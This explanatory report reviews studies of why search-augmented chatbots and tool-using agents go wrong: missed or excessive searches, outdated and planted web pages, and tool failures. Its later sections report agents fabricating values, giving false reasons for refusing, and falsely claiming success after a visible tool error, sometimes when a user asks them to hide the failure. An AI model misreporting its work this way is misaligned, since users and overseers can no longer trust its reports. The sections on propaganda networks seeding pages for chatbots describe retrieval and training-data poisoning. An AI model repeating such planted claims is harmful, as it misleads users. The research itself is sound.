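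Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search, so a model can apparently indicate that it lacks a fact and still not look it up. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told most of the models to search only for current information or obscure facts. However, Grok 4 Fast received that instruction and still searched often, while GPT-5 mini never received it because of a coding error. The researchers ran each question once and discarded the search results for Gemini because their detector did not work, so the figures describe particular set-ups more than the models themselves.

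A chatbot may not search even when a question contains an explicit cue to do so. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), updated with tests from August 2026, used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and got none of the others right.

### When models search too much

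Making every question trigger a search would prevent missed searches, but some searches are unnecessary and others replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kale also asked 783 questions about fixed facts from before the cutoffs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of them. Searching corrected 295 answers that the model got wrong without search, but spoiled 33 that it got right. In another 210 cases, the model was right either way, so the search only added cost.

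Searching does more harm when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, some left out necessary information, and some, such as how many eggs tigers lay, had a false premise. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of replies that correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The amount of computation per correct response doubled.

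The false-premise questions are the most relevant to the Maduro case, because a rule that makes a chatbot less ready to deny a real raid could also make it more ready to accept an invented one. On these questions, the share of correct responses fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop. Without it the average loss is about four percentage points, so the risk is real but looks modest for the larger models. However, the models searched a copy of Wikipedia, where a false rumour is less likely to turn up than on the open web.

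### Does the model know what year it is?

A system can underestimate the need for a search because the model treats the end of its training data as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked the model for the current year directly, and they gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next verb. "Was" places the year in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was".

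In 13 models that had completed only pretraining, the implied year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. The year a model reports when asked comes instead from later training on example conversations. When the researchers shifted every year in those examples, the reported year shifted with them. Neither process gives the model information about how long it has been in use.

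A model that knows today's date may still not know its own cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. They compared the last quarter for which a model answered well above chance with the last quarter for which it regularly claimed to know the answer. For GPT-5, both were the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy dropped to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it regularly claimed to know the answers for another seven quarters. A system that searched only when this model said it didn't know the answer would miss many of the questions that needed a search.

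With GPT-5, such a rule would err in the other direction, triggering many unnecessary searches. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from before its cutoff in the main comparison, yet it got 75% of those right when made to choose among options. It denied knowing every fact from after its cutoff, which is what a search rule needs. But every question in this test named a date, and a question about Maduro without one gives the model nothing to compare with its cutoff.

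A model's stated confidence is hard to use as a substitute. In Kale's tests, the models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well without search, but all four became overconfident with it. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

### Remedies and what they cost

Searching by default for current events would be the most direct fix for the Maduro error. Kale estimates that each search costs about one cent, or $10,000 a day for a service that handles a million such questions a day, and searching also adds delay. Kale also tested a simple program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy on the 288 questions was 85% to 91% with this program, up from 61% to 71% with the models' built-in search. For GPT-5, skipped searches can explain at most 8 of the roughly 20 percentage points gained. The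 rest must come from what the searches returned and how the model used it.

Searching by default for current events also doesn't solve the original problem, because the system still has to recognise that a question is about a current event. A narrower rule would be to search before sending any reply that denies a reported event. This rule would have triggered a search before both denials on January 3, but not for most textbook questions, though none of these studies tested it.

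Stating the date in the instructions reliably changes the year that some models report, but has much less effect on the rest of their behavior. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to expect a line giving the current year, then tried 351 different years. The model reported the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. The best result among the larger models was 53.3%, for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. Neither experiment measured whether a date leads to more searches. Since time cues in the question do, and a date takes only a few words to add, including one in the instructions seems worthwhile, though it doesn't seem reliable enough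 to depend on.

Adding "as of" and a date to an answer lets the reader judge how old the information is. Perplexity's denial contained such a phrase, which CJR concedes made it technically accurate, but it was still misleading because the rest of the reply said the news was probably false. It would have been better if the reply had also admitted that the model could not rule out later events. The date also has to be right, and the developer's stated cutoff may be too late. Llama-3.3-70B's official cutoff is December 2023, ten quarters after its accuracy on Qian and colleagues' economic facts had fallen to chance.

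## Why do outdated and unreliable pages mislead a model that has the right page too?

A search often returns the page with the right answer together with pages that contradict it. The model then has to choose one answer, with little to judge the pages by except their wording, date and source.

### How old pages stay in circulation

When a rule changes, the pages that describe the old rule usually stay online. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on voting rules in ten US states, in English and Spanish. Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election to confirm a ballot signature that officials could not match, but a newer law makes the limit five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old limit. All six also told users, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania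 could reject a mail-in ballot just because the date on the envelope was wrong or missing, although a court had ruled against this in 2025.

The researchers suspect that up-to-date information on Arizona's rules is hard to find, because even the best chatbot did poorly there and the gap between chatbots was narrow. They advise election officials to check their own websites for outdated pages, old PDFs and material from past elections. However, the models may also have learned the old rules in training, and the audit cannot separate the two causes. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and the researchers think the model had not searched in most of those cases.

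A system can also use an old version of a page after the owner has corrected it, because the system's index keeps the old text until the next refresh. Private document stores can also contain outdated text. In the airline example, the archived bereavement policy may be stored beside the current one under almost the same title, with nothing to mark it as superseded.

Ranking does little to help. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical industry pipeline that splits documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pipeline retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, and a second model reorders them by relevance. Neither step uses the date, so the airline's old and new policies get similar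 scores because they share most of their wording. The paper lists 16 types of error but leaves out faults in the document collection itself, so a team could check for all 16, find none, and still have the old policy turn up.

### What one outdated passage does

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from outdated passages. They used a program to find sentences that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A small language model then separated changes of fact from rewording, with 96.8% accuracy. For each changed fact, a larger model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer, each supported by the matching version of the sentence. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

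In the first test, a search that ranked pages by matching words returned a current page in its top five results for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated page for 88.4%. An ordinary search was therefore about as likely to find the old fact as the new one.

The researchers then gave models a fixed set of passages. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a false or misleading answer −1. Llama 3.1 70B had an average score of 88.7% when it was given the current passage and two passages on similar subjects that did not contain the answer. It gave false answers 4.3% of the time. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two passages, the score fell to 67.0% and the share of false answers rose to 14.1%. The score of a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 73.1% to 34.6%. The researchers had told the models the current date and when each document was last modified,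 and had asked them to prefer recent information.

Outdated passages did more harm when the search returned no current passage alongside them. Models then gave more false answers than when the search returned neither version of the fact, in which case they often declined to answer. An outdated passage contains a specific answer to the user's question, so the model has no obvious reason to decline.

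Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which passages were current. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both the outdated and current passages correctly, 4.2% of its answers were false, compared with 72.7% when it misjudged both. When it recognised the outdated passage as outdated but did not recognise the current one as current, 35.9% of its answers were false, so recognising that a page is old does not always stop a model from using it.

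The models date from 2024 and have at most 70 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, whereas old pages on the open web vary more in wording and origin, which could make them easier or harder to spot.

### Why "pick the newest page" fails

A model can do well on a test like HoH by always choosing the newest document. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the distractors in HoH and a similar benchmark were older than the gold evidence. They built TREKBench-Ctrl to remove this shortcut.

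One of their examples concerns the record for the most Grammy wins for Album of the Year, an award that sound engineers can share. A page from before February 2024 has two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied at four wins. A model could avoid this outdated page by choosing a newer one, but three pages dated 2026 are also misleading. One names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which is accurate but answers a narrower question, about artists only. Another repeats the old tie because somebody republished the old text with a new date. The third makes the invented claim that an engineer named John Hanes has six wins. A model that picks the newest page could end up with any of these three.

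TREKBench-Ctrl has 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Each comes with a fixed set of documents that includes the gold evidence and up to 20 distractors. The researchers tested four mixtures of distractors. In the first, every distractor was outdated. In the second, half were outdated and half were off-scope, like the page about Taylor Swift. In the third, half were planted, either old pages with new dates or copies of the gold evidence with a few words changed to support a false answer. The planted pages had suspicious web addresses such as totally-real-news.info. The fourth was the same as the third but hid all the addresses.

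GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from the gold evidence alone. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% with outdated distractors, 55.6% with off-scope pages added, 43.1% with planted pages and 34.0% with the addresses hidden. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 70.1% to 34.7% across the same conditions. The mixtures had similar lengths, so the amount of text does not explain the drop. The number of outdated distractors made no clear difference in a separate test on 64 questions, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with five and 57.8% with 20.

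To test how much the models relied on pages' labels, Hu and colleagues swapped dates and web addresses between pages without changing the text. Swapping dates between the gold evidence and the outdated distractors lowered scores by 7.3 percentage points, and swapping web addresses between the gold evidence and the planted pages lowered them by 23.6. Considering a page's date and address is sensible, but a publisher can put any date on a page, and a model that relies this heavily on labels is easy to fool.

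Planted pages rarely make up half the results of an ordinary search, so the 34.0% figure is not an estimate for ordinary searches. The hardest setting may also be slightly unfair, because without an address, a reader can detect a doctored copy of the gold evidence only by comparing it with the other documents. Two people checked 30 questions and could still identify the correct answer to each, but Hu and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the other questions had become ambiguous. The order of difficulty is more reliable than the exact numbers. In the same paper's tests with live search, most failures of two leading models also came after retrieval.

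### When a page contradicts what the model learned

Retrieved pages can also conflict with the model's learned knowledge. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes this conflict with two probabilities:

P(a | q) and P(a | q, c)

The first is the probability of answer a to question q from learned knowledge alone. The second is its probability once the retrieved text c is in the context. If the two probabilities are highest for different answers, a standard RAG system can give the page's answer, because the model generates its answer directly from a context that includes the page. Whether it should depends on whether the page or the learned knowledge is wrong. On the day of Maduro's capture, the news pages were right and the learned knowledge was out of date. A planted page, however, may be wrong when the learned knowledge is right.

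*ClashEval* (2024) gave models documents that contained errors. GPT-4o, then among the most advanced models, replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. It did so less often when the document's answer was further from the truth. Models also deferred to documents more when they were less certain of their own answer. This behaviour is reasonable, but it offers little protection against a small, believable error such as last year's deadline.

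*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile the very different rates found in other experiments. Models kept their learned answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped one name for another in a passage. They followed the false passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and written for the purpose. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for learned knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible context contradicted that knowledge.

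These figures come from conflicts with a single source. The same paper reports that when several sources disagree, models tend to favour the one that matches what they learned in training. This may partly explain why outdated passages did so much damage in HoH. The benchmark's facts changed in the second half of 2024, so models trained earlier had probably learned the old versions, which the outdated passages would have confirmed.

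Models also seem hardest to correct where correction is most needed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context influenced models' answers least for facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted this resistance to context better than its popularity did. The training data probably contains several versions of such a fact, which would explain the resistance. Retrieving today's news may therefore be less likely to change a model's answer than retrieving a page about a settled but obscure fact.

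The user seldom learns that there was a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models that went wrong most often did so through silent adoption, following the conflicting document without noting a problem. The most plausible documents, which were about psychology, misled models the most and prompted the fewest warnings. GPT and Claude models kept their learned answer most often, while Gemini behaved more like the downloadable models.

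Sometimes a model identified the conflict but did not mention it to the user. Gemini and two downloadable models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in their explanations to the user. Claude noted it more often in its explanations. Every model that flagged a conflict was more likely to keep its learned answer, but Gemini and Qwen models sometimes flagged the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway. This resembles what Ouyang and colleagues saw with outdated passages.

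### Planted pages on topics that few people cover

Unlike outdated pages, some pages were never true, and some publishers put them online for search engines and chatbots to find. These pages are most likely to mislead a model in what researchers call a data void, a topic that reliable sources barely cover. The search may then find no page with the right answer, leaving the model with only the planted page to work from.

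The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*.

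Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation. Their audit is small and covers a single day in April 2025. Results also varied between products, with Gemini 2.5 Flash supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

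#### Training or search?

The two groups also disagree about how the false claims get into the answers. "LLM grooming" means flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them. Alyukov and colleagues treat this mainly as an attack on training data. NewsGuard also includes search. In a passage quoted by Meduza (2025), it accuses the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the term covers.

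The links in models' answers favour search over training as the explanation. In the Manchester and Bern audit, nearly all of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites responded to prompts about narrow claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of prompts, so they attribute the links to data voids instead. But a link shows only that a search found the page. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything, so counting links cannot rule out an effect of training. A propaganda network can also fill a data void on purpose, so both explanations may be true.

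DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data and found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. In some cases a major downloadable model could reproduce such material almost word for word. This shows that some of it reached the model's training data, but not that the model presents the claims as true when someone asks about the subject. The earlier experiments with Chinese state media make this plausible.

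The largest recent audit of sources again points to search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. By contrast, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found little difference between five languages, but Russian was not among them.

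Asking the same questions with search switched off would help show where a false claim came from. If the claim disappears, the search supplied it. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, and blocking the website will not remove it.

#### Why the audits disagree

The rates in recent audits range from a few percent to about 70%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked for topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On those topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each. These figures show how badly a model can do when its search finds little else, but they don't measure how it does in ordinary use. They also include contested claims, which are not necessarily false.

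The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. Counting the unattributed claims as failures, along with the endorsements, raises the failure rate from about one in six to almost half.

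The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Maristany de las Casas put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to chatbots. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures include answers that challenged the source they cited. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

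Audits with broader questions are more reassuring. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, built a tool for large-scale chatbot audits and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. The chatbots did so even less on general questions about Ukraine than on questions about specific Kremlin narratives. When they presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by states. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse.

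Together, the audits suggest that someone who asks a general question about the war is unlikely to get propaganda presented as fact. The risk is much higher for a narrow question about an event that only propaganda sites have covered, and users also have the fewest ways to check the answer to such a question.

### Which remedies work

Giving more weight to recent pages is an obvious remedy for outdated ones. One method that Hu and colleagues tested multiplies each document's relevance score by

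w = 2^(−(d/365)²)

where d is the document's age in days, counted back from the end of the year the question is about. A document one year old keeps half its score, and a document two years old keeps one sixteenth. The formula also penalises a correct page about something that has not changed for two years, and it gives almost full marks to an old page with a forged date.

HoH shows that this kind of weighting can push current pages out of the results along with outdated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues added a similar formula to their search engine, the chance of an outdated page appearing in the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the chance of a current page appearing also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%. Reordering passages by relevance alone did not keep outdated ones out either. With the better of two embedding models, it raised the share of questions with a current passage in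 the top five from 73.1% to 77.5%, and the share with an outdated one from 55.1% to 56.8%.

The order of the passages also matters, and its effect differs between models. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9% when the current one came first and 61.0% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.8% with the current passage first and 61.5% with it last. A developer who changes models would have to test the order again.

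Hu and colleagues compared three remedies with simply answering from all the documents. Reranking kept the ten documents with the best combined score for relevance and date. Filtering asked the model to discard documents that were irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy, and then to answer from the rest. The structured-evidence method had the model list the answer that each document supported, with the key passage, and then compare the candidates. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 70.8% on gold evidence alone:

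| Method | Outdated pages | Outdated and off-scope | Planted pages added | Planted pages, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured evidence | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

With 144 questions, a difference of two or three points is three or four questions, so most of the gaps in the first two columns mean little. All three remedies scored slightly below the direct answer when the distractors were only outdated, and none came close to the score on gold evidence alone.

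Against planted pages, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 14.5 points when the addresses were visible and by 9.1 when they were hidden. Qwen3.8-27B improved by a similar amount. This suggests that both models could judge the documents better than they did when simply asked for an answer. Results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, are unclear because the paper gives its accuracy with filtering and visible addresses as 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in another.

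The structured-evidence method cut GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 35.4% in one setting, possibly because listing every document's answer gives planted claims the same weight as real ones. Reranking lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 61.8% to 56.3% with off-scope pages and from 43.1% to 36.8% with planted ones, although it helped slightly when the addresses were hidden.

Information about sources helps a model as long as it isn't misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored 9.1 points higher with web addresses visible than with them hidden, but real propaganda sites rarely have names as suspicious as the ones in the test. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of state-directed sites for chatbots to exclude, but such a list would miss copies on other sites. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an RT article in three languages through a repost on an Azerbaijani website. An exclusion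 list also wouldn't fill a data void with reliable coverage, so the system would still have to tell users that it had found nothing trustworthy.

Organisations have more control over their own documents. Leung and colleagues recommend filtering by metadata, stored fields such as a document's source or section. A field that marks a policy as superseded would let the search skip it without guessing from dates. In HoH, Llama 3.1 70B scored almost 22 points higher when a harmless passage took the place of an outdated one. An airline that removes its old bereavement policy from the index could hope for a similar gain on questions about the fare, without changing the model.

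## How does a failed tool call turn into a confident statement?

A tool may return a single number, without the date, address and surrounding text that can help a model judge a web page. Developers often use tools to reach data that no public page contains, such as a customer's bank balance, so the model may have nothing to compare the number with.

### A tool call, step by step

The developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments (the inputs it needs). When a customer asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, the model writes a call to the banking tool with the account number as the argument. The harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, sends the call to the bank's server and puts the server's response in the model's context. The model then writes its answer.

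Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe these steps as

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

The model uses the question, its instructions and the set of available tools to choose a tool and write a call. The tool returns a payload, and the model then writes the answer. If the question is about an account balance, the model has access to the payload but not to the true balance. If the payload is wrong, the model can detect the error only from something odd in the payload or by making another call.

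The call can fail in three ways that matter here. The server may time out and return an error status, which is a signalled failure. It may return the status "ok" with #Zx!! where the balance should be, which is an unsignalled failure that anyone reading the payload could spot. Or it may return "ok" with another customer's balance, which no one could identify as a mistake from the payload.

Even a reported error does not always reach the model. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, the model receives tool errors and can try to recover from them, but it never receives protocol errors, according to the standard's *Errors* page. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the standard, therefore reclassifies invalid arguments as tool errors so that the model can correct its call.

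### Unusable payloads marked as successes

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems in 16 areas, including banking, flights and medical results. No model could know the answers from training. The harness forced the model to call the tool and returned the same unusable payload on every call, so the only correct response was to report that the lookup had failed.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each response one of four labels. Suppose the banking tool returned #Zx!! instead of a balance. An honest report withholds the balance and explains that the service returned an unreadable value. An unfaithful refusal also withholds it but gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances. A hedged response includes #Zx!! with a warning that it may be corrupted. A fabrication presents a value without any warning, whether #Zx!! itself or an invented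 balance of $4,182.30. The study counts fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, regardless of intent.

The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool's description said it could provide. On the other 336, a refusal that blamed the tool's limits could be true, and the judging model tended to mislabel it. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received instructions like those a company might write, including one to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It was dishonest in 14.10% of its responses, and nearly all of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

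| Failure | Status in the payload | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by a "redacted" placeholder | OK | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | OK | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | OK | 14.0% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The model did worst when other text appeared where the value should have been and, among the unsignalled failures, best when the value was plainly absent. The overall rate also reflects the test's design, which used each failure type equally often. Without the two signalled types, the average would be 18.8%.

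Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. For three other models, Sethi and colleagues report only how much fabrication rose when company-style instructions replaced neutral ones. It rose by 6.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 5.5 for the main model. Absolute rates were higher on the smaller models. A model labelled the responses, and a person checked only 30 of them, agreeing with the model on 94.4% of those that counted towards the main results.

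### Payloads with part of the data missing

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, with one of the tools made to fail. The faulted runs ended in fabrication, defined as asserting any wrong or unsupported value, 5.5% of the time for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%), but it fabricated more than three times as often and was much less likely to admit when it had failed.

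The most harmful fault returned only some of the data, and 38.3% of those runs ended in fabrication. In one, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of only 3.5% for responses cut off early, but in their test the text stopped before the requested value, whereas here the returned rows were enough to calculate a believable total.

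Kaynar and colleagues then made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. They attribute this to "silent ingestion", in which the agent immediately accepts the faulty data and builds its answer on it. When the returned data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

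Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific databases in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or altered. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' own APIs (the interfaces programs use to query them) and 25 in the wrappers, the code that adapts an API for an agent. The agent generally told the user about login failures and unavailable services, but often did not mention that a wrapper might have cut the results short. The researchers searched documentation and bug reports for likely faults before testing, so the 91 cases do not show how often ordinary calls fail.

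Another kind of silent failure occurs when a server doesn't recognize part of a request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The query "vp" with the range "51,200" returned 28,417 people. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned none, and writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit. All of these calls returned a success code.

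When agents used such services for ordinary tasks, 94 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those runs, the agent told the user there were no matches, and in 12% it supplied its own figure. Eleven agents tried other search terms, but none worked. Li and colleagues accessed the services through Monid, a company they are affiliated with.

### Passing on bad data and making up a value

A user would see a confident wrong answer in each of these examples, but the faults differ. The agent that reported $32,000 passed on bad data. Its arithmetic was right for the rows it had, so the answer would pass a groundedness check. Repeating #Zx!! as a balance is the same fault. The invented $4,182.30 is a hallucination in the narrow sense, which the failed tool triggered.

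One agent in the tests by Li and colleagues received an empty result and answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". That figure may have come from the model's training and could be a fair estimate, but the user couldn't tell from the answer that the database hadn't supplied it.

The 14.10% combines repeated and invented values, which need different checks. Searching the payload for each stated value would catch the invented balance but not #Zx!!, which the payload contains. Requiring the balance field to contain a number would catch #Zx!! before the model saw it. Neither check would catch the $32,000 if the rows were well formed and the first check accepted correct sums.

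### Wrong values that look normal

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied tool outputs that were complete and well-formed but false. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, uses a program that alters a tool's output before the agent sees it. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered output gave that amount to Store A. Checking the original table, which the program left unchanged, would have revealed the error, but checking whether $450,000 was a reasonable figure would not have.

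On 118 tasks, the altered outputs lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework (the software that connects the model to its tools). Other models also did worse, by varying amounts. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68%.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, some with a fault injected partway through. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms rather than detection.

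Models trained to reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. However, Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. The first study compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning may help a given agent question partial data, but developers can't assume that a reasoning model is safer.

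*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports the highest error rates. Agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server made a mistake, such as ignoring one condition, and returned the same wrong count on every attempt. Seven downloadable models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs on average. Three versions of GPT-5.6, a more recent OpenAI model, did so in 59.0% to 89.4%. The catalogue never showed the records themselves, so an agent could detect the error only by running extra queries.

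Dip and colleagues also tested 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them responded to at least one plausible mistake with a success code and wrong or incomplete results. In the worst case, the returned count was 691 times too large.

### False claims of success after a visible error

A model can also misreport an error that it has clearly received. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 requests together with a record showing that the necessary tool had failed. Without special instructions, the models falsely claimed in 22.8% of responses that something had succeeded. A model might, for example, claim to have verified a web page that never loaded.

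This appears to contradict the 0.0% that Sethi and colleagues found for reported errors, but most of the false claims came from requests that pressured the model. In the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. It was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero with neutral requests, as in the earlier study. The tasks also differed between kinds of request, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

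### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

In studies that tested both kinds of failure, models handled reported errors better than unreported ones. Zhu, Ma and colleagues' *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark called ToolMaze. Even when told in the prompt that tools might fail, the models recovered from unreported errors about 37 percentage points less often than from reported ones.

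The exact rates depend on what each study counted. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, every call failed and the only correct response was to say so. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents another way to reach the right answer and counted any wrong value as a fabrication. Their rate of 14.7% in runs with timeouts may include mistakes by agents that tried another route. Kraishan measured how often agents noticed faults rather than how often they gave false answers, and counted a fault as missed if the agent spotted it but didn't mention it. ToxicBench's main figure is the drop in completed tasks.

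None of the studies estimates how often users receive a false answer because of a tool. That rate would be

P(false answer) = Σ P(f) × P(false answer | f)

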